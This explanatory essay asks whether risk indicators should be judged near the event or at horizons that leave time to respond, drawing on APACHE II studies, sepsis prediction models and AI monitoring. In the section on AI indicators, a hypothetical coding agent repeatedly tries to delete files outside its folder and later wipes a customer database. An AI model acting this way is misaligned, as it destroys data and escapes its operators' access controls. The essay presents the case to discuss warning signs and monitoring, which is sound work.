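# Should Risk Indicators for Deployed AI Be Judged Only Near the Event, Where They Are Most Accurate?

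## Severity scores, prediction horizons and AI risk indicators

A risk indicator is any score, flag or sign that people use to predict a harmful event or a failure. Hospitals score patients to estimate who is likely to die, weather services read radar for the rotation that precedes a tornado, and companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems look for signs that a system is about to fail or do damage. An indicator's accuracy can depend heavily on when someone reads it. Zhidilyaev, Berikashvili and colleagues (2025), in *APACHE II and NUTRIC Scores for Mortality Prediction in Chronic Critical Illness*, found that a standard severity score, APACHE II, was most accurate for long-stay intensive-care patients with brain injuries in the last week before death. Warnings about AI systems may or may not follow the same pattern, but anyone who evaluates them has to decide how long before the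 event to measure their accuracy.

### APACHE II

APACHE II, the second version of the Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation, is a points system for adults in intensive care. *APACHE II* (Knaus, Draper and colleagues, 1985) presented the system and reported that the risk of dying in hospital rose closely with the score across 5,815 admissions at 13 American hospitals. Newer versions exist, but *Critical Care Scoring Systems* (Berry, 2025) still lists APACHE II among the most commonly used scores of its kind.

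Staff calculate an APACHE II score by adding three sets of points. Up to 60 come from 12 physiological measurements, including temperature, blood pressure, heart rate, blood acidity and level of consciousness. Age adds 0 points for patients aged 44 or under, 5 for a 70-year-old and 6 from the age of 75. Severe long-standing illness, such as cirrhosis of the liver or kidney failure that requires dialysis, adds up to 5. *External validation of the intensive care national audit & research centre (ICNARC)*, a Scottish study that used APACHE II as its comparator, gives these maximums. Scores therefore range from 0 to 71, and a higher score means a sicker patient.

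The score uses the worst value of each of the 12 measurements from the patient's first 24 hours in the unit, and under the original design staff don't recalculate it later in the stay. *Severity of illness* (Lockrem, Lopez and colleagues, 1991) explains that the score should reflect the patient's condition on arrival, without the response to treatment or any problems that develop in the unit. A patient who scores 15 on the first day and catches a serious infection on the tenth still has a score of 15.

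That makes sense because the original purpose was to compare groups of patients. A hospital that admits sicker people will see more deaths even if its care is excellent, so a fair comparison has to adjust for how ill the patients were at the start. Lockrem and colleagues made this adjustment for 613 patients in a surgical unit at the Cleveland Clinic. They entered each patient's score and a number for the diagnosis into an equation to get a probability of death in hospital. The probabilities added up to about 140 expected deaths, but 96 patients died. The ratio of actual to expected deaths was 0.68, which suggests that the unit did better than the hospitals in the reference data. *Why should we not use APACHE II for performance measurement and benchmarking?* points out that survival has improved over the decades, so old scores tend to overestimate deaths and make today's units look better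 than they are.

Predicting what will happen to one patient is different from predicting how many in a group will die. Thibault (1997), in *Prognosis and Clinical Predictive Models for Critically Ill Patients*, describes an extreme case in which a model correctly predicts that 50 of 100 patients will die, but doctors who used it to name the 50 could in theory be wrong about every patient. People also make mistakes when they calculate scores. In *Application of a population-based severity scoring system to individual patients*, by Booth, Short and colleagues (2005), 56 trained research staff scored three case histories, and 86% of the totals were wrong. The cases were harder than those in earlier studies, which may explain part of the error rate. Random mistakes largely cancel out across a large group, but not for one patient whose treatment depends on falling above or below a cut-off of 25.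 Booth and colleagues concluded that the score should not be the only basis for deciding who gets scarce care.

### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a hospital raises an alarm for every patient who scores 20 or more. Of five patients, the two who later died had scored 20 and 25, and the three who survived had scored 10, 15 and 22.

Sensitivity is the share of events that had an alarm. Both patients who died had one, so sensitivity is 100%. Specificity is the share of non-events that had no alarm. Two of the three survivors had none, so specificity is 67%. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that were followed by the event, here two of three. If the hospital raises its threshold to 23, the false alarm disappears and specificity rises to 100%, but one of the two deaths comes without an alarm and sensitivity drops to 50%.

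AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. Suppose two patients who died scored 20 and 25, and three survivors scored 10, 15 and 22. Pairing each death with each survivor gives six pairs, and the patient who died has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Ho, Dobb and colleagues (2005), in *A comparison of admission and worst 24-hour Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation*, calculated an AUROC of 0.846 for APACHE II predictions across 11,107 admissions to an Australian unit, and 0.838 when they used only measurements from the moment of arrival.

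The base rate is how often the event occurs in the group under watch, and it has a large effect on what an alarm is worth. The relationship is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If 200 of 1,000 patients will die, an alarm with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will go off for 180 of them and for 80 of the patients who survive, so 69% of its alarms are correct. If only 10 of 1,000 patients will die, the same alarm will go off for 9 of them and for 99 of the patients who survive, so only 8% of its alarms are correct.

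Because AUROC does not reflect this drop, some researchers advise against using it for rare events. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reject that advice, arguing that AUROC properly measures ranking whether the event is common or rare. They also hold that no AUROC is high enough by itself to make a model "useful", because ranking does not account for the consequences of mistakes. Their example is a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who choose more extensive surgery at an estimated risk of 10% accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one, a ratio that may be reasonable for a cancer but not for some other disease. Ranking also does not show whether the probabilities are realistic. If every estimate were divided by 100, the AUROC would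 stay the same, but every patient would appear to be safe.

### Horizon, lead time and response time

None of these measures contains a clock. A tornado warning is a familiar way to add one.

The horizon is the period ahead over which someone makes or judges a prediction. For example, American forecasters issue a tornado "watch" hours ahead, when conditions over a wide area favour tornadoes. They issue a tornado "warning" when someone has seen a tornado or radar shows rotation in a storm, usually only minutes ahead.

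Lead time is the time between a warning and the event. If the warning goes out at 5:00 and the tornado reaches a street at 5:13, people on that street had 13 minutes. The US National Weather Service aims for an average lead time of at least 13 minutes. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the service divides each tornado's path into one-minute segments, calculates the lead time for each, and enters a zero wherever no warning was in force. A separate target allows up to 71% of warnings to be false alarms, a positive predictive value of only 29%. The service met the false-alarm target in nine of the 12 years examined, but it consistently missed its targets for lead time and for the share of each tornado's path under warning.

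Response time is the time it takes for people to decide on a response and for that response to take effect. A family might need two minutes to get to its basement, and a hospital half an hour to move its patients away from the windows. A thirteen-minute warning is therefore long enough for the family but not for the hospital. Asked about the ideal warning time, a federal researcher similarly told Claims Journal (2013), an insurance trade publication, that "it depends". A forecaster in the same article said that earlier warnings are usually less accurate and less certain.

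### Prediction and detection

Predicting an event means warning of it before it begins, rather than detecting it once it is under way. In the 1980s, according to Claims Journal, American tornado warnings typically went out four minutes after someone had spotted a funnel, which made them detections with a lead time of minus four minutes.

Detection can still leave time to act if the harm arrives later than the event that causes it. The US Geological Survey (USGS) says in its *earthquake early warning overview* that its ShakeAlert system does not predict earthquakes. Instruments pick up an earthquake that has already started, and the system estimates its location and strength. According to USGS, the resulting notice comes seconds to tens of seconds before the shaking reaches people, which is enough time to get under a table or for automatic controls to protect equipment. Whether this counts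 as detection or prediction depends on the event chosen, because ShakeAlert gives no warning before the earthquake starts but a short one before the shaking reaches a house some distance away. An accuracy figure for any warning system therefore means little unless the event is specified.

### Three kinds of AI indicator

The choice of event is less obvious for AI systems than for deaths or tornadoes, and it depends on the kind of indicator.

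An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, for instance by searching the web, reading what it finds and deciding where to look next. A run is one attempt at a task, and the event to predict is a failed run, such as one that ends in a wrong answer. A monitor scores the agent during the run. The simplest monitor uses the confidence that the agent expresses in words. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested this on long research tasks, comparing the agent's confidence partway through with its confidence at the end. It makes sense to measure the prediction horizon in steps or as the share of the run remaining, because one run can take far longer than another.

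A capability flag is a test result showing that a model has reached, or is near, a capability level that someone has defined as dangerous. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs extra safeguards once it could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. The developer tests each new model with questions about laboratory problems and treats a score near that of trained virologists as a flag. The event is the model crossing the capability threshold, not an attack, which might come years later or never. The flag is therefore a detection if the model has already crossed the threshold, even if nobody has misused it yet, and a prediction about the model's successors if it hasn't.

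A precursor is an observable sign that comes before an incident and might have warned of it. For example, a company's coding agent tries several times in one month to delete files outside its assigned folder. Access controls block each attempt, and a log records it. The next month an engineer loosens the controls, and the agent wipes a customer database. The loss of the database is the event, and the blocked deletions are precursors. These are easy to identify afterwards, but to know whether they would have been a useful warning, the company would also need to know what share of such attempts are followed by an incident, which is the positive predictive value.

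A failed run is the event to predict for someone monitoring that run, but it may be a precursor for someone trying to predict incidents across a company. An indicator's AUROC for predicting failed runs therefore can't be used as its AUROC for predicting those incidents, even when both are calculated from the same logs.

### The question and three answers

People could judge an AI risk indicator in three ways. They could judge it close to the event, where it is most accurate, or at the horizons where a response could still take effect, whatever its accuracy there. They could also report its accuracy at every horizon and let each user look up the figure that matches their own response time.

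## The case for judging an indicator where it is most accurate

Some patients survive the emergency that brought them into intensive care but still need intensive care weeks later, a condition doctors call chronic critical illness. Their recovery is hard to predict, partly because a severity score from the first day describes a crisis that has since passed. Zhidilyaev and colleagues tested whether one such score, APACHE II, would predict death better if staff calculated it later in the stay. They used the records of 328 adults with brain injuries, mostly strokes, at a Russian intensive-care centre. The median stay in intensive care was 29 days, and 60 patients (18%) died in hospital.

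The records contained 380 assessments, each with an APACHE II score and a NUTRIC score, which measures nutritional risk. For patients who died, the researchers sorted the assessments into three windows by how long before death they were made. They calculated an AUROC for each window and looked for the cut-off with the highest combined sensitivity and specificity.

| Time before death | Cases / non-cases | APACHE II AUROC (95% confidence interval) | NUTRIC AUROC | APACHE II cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity |
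|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 days | 19 / 361 | 0.883 (0.808–0.958) | 0.839 | 19 | 89.5% | 73.1% |
| 8–14 days | 14 / 347 | 0.807 (0.730–0.884) | 0.778 | 18 | 85.7% | 66.0% |
| 15 days or more | 30 / 317 | 0.671 (0.575–0.767) | 0.681 | 21 | 43.3% | 85.2% |

The confidence intervals, which are the ranges of values that fit the data reasonably well, are wide because there were few cases. The intervals for the last week and for 15 days or more do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two periods. The interval for 8 to 14 days overlaps both.

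Zhidilyaev and colleagues write that NUTRIC outperformed APACHE II in every window. In their table it did so only at 15 days or more, and no difference between the two scores was statistically significant.

They treat the late peak in accuracy as a limitation, because doctors and families need reliable predictions earlier in the stay. They do not conclude that doctors should judge these scores only near death. These numbers alone therefore do not justify judging an indicator where it is most accurate.

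### The argument from intended use

An indicator can reflect only the information that exists when it is measured. No measurement on a patient's first day in hospital can detect an infection that begins on the tenth, so a score calculated on the first day can't warn of a death from that infection. If the hospital discards the score for that failure, it may lose an indicator that would rise sharply if staff recalculated it on the eleventh day.

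Whether a test is fair also depends on the decision the indicator informs. *Machine Learning for Clinical Outcome Prediction After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*, a 2026 review, covers models for patients who receive a new heart valve through a catheter. A model that helps staff decide how closely to watch a patient after the procedure can legitimately use complications that occurred during it, but a model that helps them decide whether to operate can't, because those complications haven't happened yet. According to the review, it is a mistake to compare the two models as if they served the same decision. By the same reasoning, a low AUROC three weeks before death is no objection to a score that staff use only to decide whom to check tonight.

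A defender can add that short-range accuracy is enough if staff repeat the score. If a unit scores every patient on arrival and every seven days after that, each patient who dies there will have a score from the last week of life, even though nobody knew at the time that it was the last. For long-stay patients, that score will come about three and a half days before death on average. *Predicting Unplanned Transfers to the Intensive Care Unit* (2017) notes that a hospital needs to know a model's accuracy at specific horizons to decide how often to run it. A weekly run may be enough for a model that is accurate up to a week ahead, but a model that is accurate only an hour ahead has to run at least every hour.

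Finally, some responses need little notice. A nurse can recheck a patient's blood pressure within minutes, so an hour's warning is enough. Someone who can easily restart an AI agent's task may lose little by waiting until the final step to check the agent's confidence. In such cases, accuracy three weeks ahead has no practical value, and an evaluation that gives it the same weight as accuracy near the event could favour the wrong indicator.

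This is a good argument for short horizons when the response is fast. But it assumes that users will get the accuracy researchers measured close to the event, and whether they do depends on how the researchers chose their cases.

### Counting back from the event

The three windows in the Russian study are measured from the date of death. Researchers can look that date up afterwards, but a doctor treating the patient doesn't know it, and so can't tell whether today's score belongs to the window with an AUROC of 0.883 or the one with 0.671, or whether the right cut-off is 19, 18 or 21.

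*Temporal bias in case-control design* (Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem with studies that compare people who had an event with people who did not, and that take the first group's data from a fixed period before the event. Those data overrepresent signs that appear in that period. Such studies also rely on information from the future, since nobody can know in advance who is exactly three months or one week from an event.

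They demonstrated this with childbirth, whose signs develop in a familiar way. From American insurance claims, they selected 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December 2015 and 30,000 similar women who did not give birth that year. They trained models on one month of records from three months before the birth, or before a matched date for the other women. The mothers were about six months pregnant by then, and their claims reflected it. The models performed well on women selected in the same way.

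The researchers then used the models to predict, from everyone's January records, who would give birth during the year, and accuracy fell sharply. Many of the women who would give birth in October, November or December were not yet pregnant or had only just conceived, and the models classified them with high confidence as women who would not give birth. Models trained on January records did better, but not as well as the first models had done on their original, artificial task. A more complex type of model was more accurate than a simpler one on the artificial task but less accurate on the realistic one, so better modelling did not solve the problem.

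Counting back from an event can also hide early signs. Yuan and colleagues give the example of Lyme disease, which starts with a tick bite, then causes a ring-shaped rash and later arthritis. The researchers who first described it in 1976 studied patients who already had arthritis. They recognised the rash as a warning sign but missed the much earlier bite. An evaluation limited to the period just before an event could likewise miss an indicator that works earlier.

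Bach, Schrag and Begg, in *Resurrecting treatment histories of dead patients*, raised a related objection to research on care at the end of life. Studies of people who have died look back over a fixed period before death, while studies of people who are dying start when someone recognises that they are terminally ill. The two include different people and examine different parts of the illness, so results from the first may not apply to the second.

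### Who was in each window

Another problem with the Russian study is that it contains very little repeated scoring. The 328 patients had 380 assessments, an average of 1.16 each. The 60 who died had only 63 (19, 14 and 30 in the three windows). Almost all of them therefore appear in just one window, so comparing the windows mostly means comparing different people. Weekly scoring over a 29-day stay would have produced four or five assessments per patient.

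Many of the scores taken close to death were probably admission scores as well. Zhidilyaev and colleagues list admission scores for 54 of the patients who died. If those 54 scores are among the 63 assessments, as seems likely, at most nine of the 63 came from later in the stay. At least 10 of the 19 scores from the last week of life would then be admission scores of patients who died within a week of arriving.

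This suggests another explanation for the pattern. Patients who arrive in very bad condition tend to die quickly, and any severity score will identify them. Patients who die a month later may have looked much like survivors when they arrived. The AUROC would then be higher for early deaths even if nobody recalculated a score. Researchers would need several scores for each patient to find out whether recalculating the score improves the prediction for that patient.

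The comparison group also seems to change from one window to the next. The first window has 19 cases and 361 non-cases, which together make up all 380 assessments. The second has 14 and 347, a total of 361, and the third has 30 and 317, a total of 347. The second and third totals each equal the number of non-cases in the window before. Zhidilyaev and colleagues do not explain this, but they presumably removed each window's cases before analysing the next. The 361 non-cases in the first window would then include 44 scores from patients who died later, while the 317 in the last window would all come from survivors. This probably did not inflate the result for the last week, because people who will die later tend to be sicker than survivors, and including them among the non-cases makes the two groups harder to separate.

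The positive predictive value can also be calculated from the published cut-offs. In the last week, a sensitivity of 89.5% means 17 of the 19 cases set off the alarm, and a specificity of 73.1% means 97 of the 361 non-cases did too. The positive predictive value is therefore 17 ÷ (17 + 97), or 15%. At 8 to 14 days it is 12 ÷ (12 + 118), or 9%. At 15 days or more it is 13 ÷ (13 + 47), or 22%.

The window with the lowest AUROC therefore has the highest positive predictive value, because its cut-off is stricter and it contains more cases (30 of 347 assessments, compared with 19 of 380). The stricter alarm missed 17 of the 30 deaths, so APACHE II is not a better predictor at long range. But a hospital with few staff to answer alarms might reasonably care more about the share of alarms that are correct than about how well the score ranks patients. All three predictive values would probably be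 lower for new patients, since the researchers fitted each cut-off to the same data they tested it on.

If the inference about the comparison group is right, at least 13 of the 97 false alarms in the last-week window came from patients who did die in hospital, but more than two weeks later. Those alarms count as mistakes if the event is death within seven days, but not if it is death at any time during the stay.

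### Scores counted forward from admission

Researchers can avoid counting back from the event by scoring every patient on the same day after admission. *Dynamic APACHE II Score to Predict the Outcome* (Tian, Yao and colleagues, 2022) did this with the records of 6,374 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, 1,216 (19%) of whom died in hospital. The reported AUROC rose from 0.579 on day 1 to 0.666 on day 3, 0.701 on day 7, 0.807 on day 14 and 0.934 on day 28.

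The apparently strong support for late scoring comes from a sample that shrank drastically. All 6,374 patients had a score on days 1 and 2, but only 1,835 did by day 7 and 364 by day 28, fewer than 6% of the original group. The published averages imply that about 31% of those 364 later died. Day 28 stands out because most patients had died or left over the previous four weeks and the rest had clearly improved or worsened, not because it was necessarily close to death. Among those who remained, eventual survivors had an average score of 12.4 and those who died 23.2, compared with 18.0 and 19.8 for the whole sample on day 1.

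The AUROCs for the early days may not describe the whole sample. On day 2, the average score was 14.5 among patients who survived and 19.6 among those who died. If the scores in each group roughly follow a bell curve, their averages and spread imply an AUROC of about 0.74, but the reported figure is 0.587. The same calculation for day 28 gives 0.935, almost exactly the reported figure. The confidence intervals for the early days are also far too wide for a sample of 6,374 patients, but about right for 364.

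A likely explanation is that Tian and colleagues calculated every AUROC from the 364 patients who were still there on day 28. If so, the day 1 AUROC of 0.579 measures how well a first-day score predicts death among patients who stayed for at least four weeks, a group nobody could have identified on the first day.

Among all patients scored on each day, the published averages imply an AUROC that rises from roughly 0.58 on day 1 to 0.74 on day 2, 0.80 on day 7 and 0.86 on day 14. The increase from day 1 to day 2 is particularly useful evidence because the number of patients did not change. A second score, taken a day later, seems to be much more informative than the first.

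Tian and colleagues nevertheless recommended day 3, not day 28. They reasoned that early treatment matters for survival and that calculating the score every day would be too much work for staff. Their cut-off of 17 flagged 4,009 of the 6,374 patients, and 928 of those died, a positive predictive value of 23%. That is only slightly above the 19% expected from choosing patients at random. Only 4,173 patients had a day-3 score, so the calculation must have used an earlier score for the others.

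Chae, Lee and colleagues (2004), in *Usefulness of APACHE III Score on Admission*, made a cleaner comparison in South Korea. They used APACHE III, a later version of the score with 17 physiological measurements and a maximum of 299 points. They followed 4,554 patients in a surgical intensive-care unit and calculated a new score for each patient every day. For each of the first 16 days, they compared that day's score with the admission score among the patients still in the unit.

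| Day in intensive care | Patients | AUROC of admission score | AUROC of that day's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,554 | 0.893 | – |
| 2 | 2,362 | 0.869 | 0.883 |
| 4 | 1,337 | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| 7 | 720 | 0.752 | 0.801 |
| 10 | 518 | 0.731 | 0.811 |
| 16 | 294 | 0.695 | 0.814 |

The patients change from row to row of the table, but each row compares two scores for the same people, so patients leaving can't explain why the new score did better in every row. Chae and colleagues give two reasons why the admission score lost accuracy. The sickest patients had died and the healthiest had moved to ordinary wards, so those who remained were harder to tell apart. Their condition had also changed, through treatment or new illnesses that began in the unit.

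The daily score's AUROC stayed near 0.8 and did not climb towards 0.93. A recent measurement was better than an old one, but patients did not become easier to predict the longer they stayed. The admission score also lost accuracy at different rates for different conditions. After planned surgery its AUROC was below 0.7 by day 7, while for injuries to several parts of the body and diseases of the central nervous system it was still above 0.7 on day 16. Chae and colleagues suggested recalculating the score for long stays or difficult decisions, rather than every day for every patient.

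A smaller study in Hong Kong supports the same conclusion. Tsang (2001), in *Daily APACHE II Score and its Dynamic change*, followed 709 admissions over their first week and found that the most recent APACHE II score was the best predictor of death in hospital. Adding the change in the score since earlier days did not improve the prediction. At a cut-off with a 10% false alarm rate, the score still identified only about 45% of the patients who died.

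These studies support repeated scoring, but they do not show that an indicator should be judged on the last week before an event, because none of them measured how accuracy depended on the time left before death.

### Asking the question of everyone

Defenders of near-event evaluation have a good reply to the problem of counting back. A doctor can ask "Will this patient die within the next seven days?" without knowing when anyone will die, as long as the doctor asks it about every patient at every reassessment and uses only what is known at that moment. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a 2026 paper on AI in critical care, recommends much the same approach, in which a model should predict a specified outcome at a specified time and researchers should test it repeatedly during the stay. Statisticians have formal methods for this, such as landmark analysis and time-dependent AUROC.

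The last-week result in the Russian study nearly meets this standard. If the inference about the non-cases is correct, Zhidilyaev and colleagues compared the 19 assessments that preceded a death within seven days with all the other assessments. That comparison tests prediction forward in time, and it gave an AUROC of 0.883 and a positive predictive value of 15%. The result for 8 to 14 days does not meet the standard because it excludes patients who died within the first week, and nobody could have known at the time whom to exclude. The last-week figure comes mostly from first assessments, so it does not show how weekly scoring would perform over a long stay.

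Accuracy can also be higher at short horizons when researchers predict forward from a fixed point in time. Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026), in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, predicted deaths from data recorded in the first six hours of intensive care. They tested one fixed model on 9,806 patients and changed only the period in which a death counted. The AUROC was 0.937 for death within 48 hours, 0.913 within seven days and 0.897 within 30 days. The patients and scores were the same each time, so the decline cannot be explained by a different sample or new measurements.

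Another of their tests bears on the claim that information about distant events does not exist yet. They compared patients who died at different times with the same group of survivors. The AUROC was 0.952 for deaths within 48 hours and 0.838 for deaths after day 30, so the model still distinguished late deaths from survivors far better than chance, using data collected in the first six hours. These were general intensive-care patients, and the model used more than 1,500 inputs, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.671 for APACHE II. They do show that low accuracy at a long horizon may be a weakness of one particular indicator, so an evaluator should check whether another indicator could have detected the information before concluding that it did not exist.

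Switching to the forward question can lower the measured accuracy considerably. Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021), in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, tested this on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in 19,976 admissions to a Danish hospital. When they scored patients with sepsis exactly 12 hours before it began and the others at a random time, the best model had an AUROC of 0.906. When they instead asked every six hours whether sepsis would begin within the next 12 hours, the best AUROC was 0.756. It was 0.779 when they asked only when staff were already assessing a patient.

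The size of the drop depended on the type of model. When the researchers switched from counting back to asking every six hours, one type fell from 0.906 to 0.566, while another fell only from 0.777 to 0.756. Counting back therefore inflates some results much more than others, so no standard correction exists. The model with the highest score had also learned that high blood oxygen was a sign of approaching sepsis, which is medically wrong and may have come from how the researchers selected the data.

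The base rate changed even more. Counting back gave one case for every 15 non-cases, and asking every six hours gave one for every 750. Alarms from a model with 90% sensitivity and specificity would be correct 38% of the time in the first data set and about 1% in the second. This drop would be a large part of what a hospital noticed if it adopted a model because of the first result.

The choice matters for training a model as well as testing it. *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction* (Sherman, 2018) compared models for predicting abnormal potassium levels on test data that resembled real use. Models trained with prediction times set independently of the outcome had an AUROC of 0.829, compared with 0.740 for models trained with prediction times set relative to the outcome.

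Similar differences appear in the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals already use as part of a widely used electronic medical records system. Its second version calculates a new risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated it in two ways on 31,951 hospital visits, 1,049 of which involved sepsis. They first compared each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset with every other patient's highest score from the entire visit, which gave an AUROC of 0.86. They then tested, hour by hour through each visit, how well the score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%, which means about 24 false alarms for each correct one instead of six.

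The gap is sometimes narrower. Tuttle and colleagues cite another study in which a hospital had retrained the model on its own patients, and the AUROC was 0.89 by the first method and 0.84 by the second. Near-event accuracy can therefore hold up in realistic use, but a figure obtained by counting back doesn't show whether it will.

Repeated scoring also gives an indicator more chances to raise a false alarm. In the Russian study, about 27% of the assessments that were not followed by death within a week would have set off the last-week alarm. If a unit scored a patient four times and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.731⁴, or 71%. Scores for the same person tend to be similar, so the real figure would be lower, but still above the 27% for a single score.

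Hospitals often mute alarms for a while when false ones are frequent. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause after each alarm, the average AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think early false alarms silenced later alarms, so some patients had no active warning in the hours just before sepsis began, when a warning was most likely to be correct.

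## The case for judging an indicator while there is still time to act

An alarm in the last hours before sepsis begins is more likely to be correct than an earlier one, but it achieves little if a doctor has already ordered antibiotics. A warning is useful only if someone acts differently because of it, and that action takes time to work. If a hospital needs two hours to respond, an alarm one hour before the event comes too late, however accurate it is. The shortest warning time worth testing is therefore the time the response takes.

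Evaluators can design a test to require that warnings leave time to act, though they don't always make the requirement strict enough. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* describes a public dataset that labels patients as positive from six hours before the onset of sepsis. An alarm counts as correct whether it comes six hours before onset or in the last hour. If responding takes two hours, an evaluator would have to leave out alarms from the last two hours.

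The recorded time of the event can also be the wrong reference point. Staff often act on their own judgement before then, and an alarm that comes after they have acted may change nothing, even if it comes hours before the recorded time. A useful warning has to come before people would have responded anyway, and early enough for the response to work.

### The first Epic sepsis model

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much this matters for the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. The model calculated a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and a score of 6 set off the hospital's alarm. The researchers took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off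 earlier. They counted four kinds of order as signs that staff already suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures (which look for bacteria) and tests for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
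| Only scores before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUROC of 0.87 includes scores from after sepsis had begun. Before any sign of treatment, the positive predictive value was about the same as the base rate. The alarm went off for roughly a fifth of all patients and caught a fifth of the sepsis cases, which is what the hospital would have caught by picking the same number of patients at random.

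Kamran and colleagues attribute much of the difference to label leakage, an indicator's use of information that exists only because someone has already recognised the event. The label is the outcome recorded for each case. In a hypothetical case, a doctor sees at 2:00 that a patient is feverish and confused, suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. The model uses antibiotic orders from the electronic record as an input, so at 2:20 the patient's score jumps past the alarm threshold. Laboratory results arrive later, and at 2:55 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who compares the alarm with the official onset will count a correct prediction with a lead time of 35 minutes, but the alarm came 20 minutes after the doctor's order and reflected the doctor's own suspicion.

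The timing in this example is realistic. At Michigan, the median antibiotic order for a patient with sepsis came 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of the four kinds of order came first.

Leakage probably explains only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47. The record also contains less information earlier in a stay, with a median of 22 orders before the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 by the time patients met the criteria. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If that 0.09 drop measures how much harder earlier prediction is, leakage accounts for the other 0.06 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop.

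The result also depends on what counts as recognising sepsis. A lactate test was the first sign that clinicians had recognised it in 47% of cases, but 38% of lactate orders came from standard sets of tests, so some may have been routine. When the researchers counted only antibiotics and fluids, the AUROC rose from 0.47 to 0.55, which is still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) measured lead time directly in a study of 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston that used the first version of the model. Among the 2,253 visits with both sepsis and an alarm, the median lead time was zero minutes, and half of the alarms came after sepsis had begun. The alarm appeared only when staff opened the patient's record, which may have added to the delay.

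In Houston, the positive predictive value was 31% when sepsis at any point in the visit counted, and 7.6% when sepsis had to begin within six hours after the alarm. With the same change, sensitivity fell from about 41% to 15%. Ostermayer and colleagues give two different counts of alarms in the six hours before onset, 550 and 1,126, so the six-hour figures are less certain than the median lead time.

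### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022, using a different type of model that hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. The results from Michigan and Houston do not apply to it, but they are still relevant because more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original in August 2025, while 95 used its successor (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

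Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had retrained it. They again compared it with clinicians' own recognition of sepsis, dated from the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The lead times and positive predictive values below are for an alarm threshold that caught 60% of cases.

| Health system | AUROC before onset | AUROC before recognition | Median lead time before onset | Median lead time before recognition | Positive predictive value |
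|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.3 hours | 7.1 hours | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 0.82 | 10.3 hours | 3.4 hours | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.9 hours | 1.4 hours | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 20% |

The AUROC barely fell, so the failure of the first version was not inevitable. But Emory and MetroHealth, the two systems with the highest AUROCs, had the shortest lead times before onset. Most of their sepsis cases began in the emergency department, typically within five hours of arrival, which may have made them easier to recognise but left little time for a warning. A hospital that chose an indicator by AUROC alone could end up with one that gave its staff less time to act.

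These lead times exclude the 40% of cases that had no alarm at that threshold. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable then. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

Staff could see the alarms during this study. Because the definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, an alarm that prompted staff to order both could help create the event it predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy, although the rate of sepsis did not change after the model's introduction.

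In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by hiding the scores from staff. They ran a retrained second version of the model on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. Under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, and at the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the alarm caught 82% of cases, with a positive predictive value of 11% and a median lead time of 3.4 hours. Under two other common definitions, the median lead times were 4.5 and 1.4 hours.

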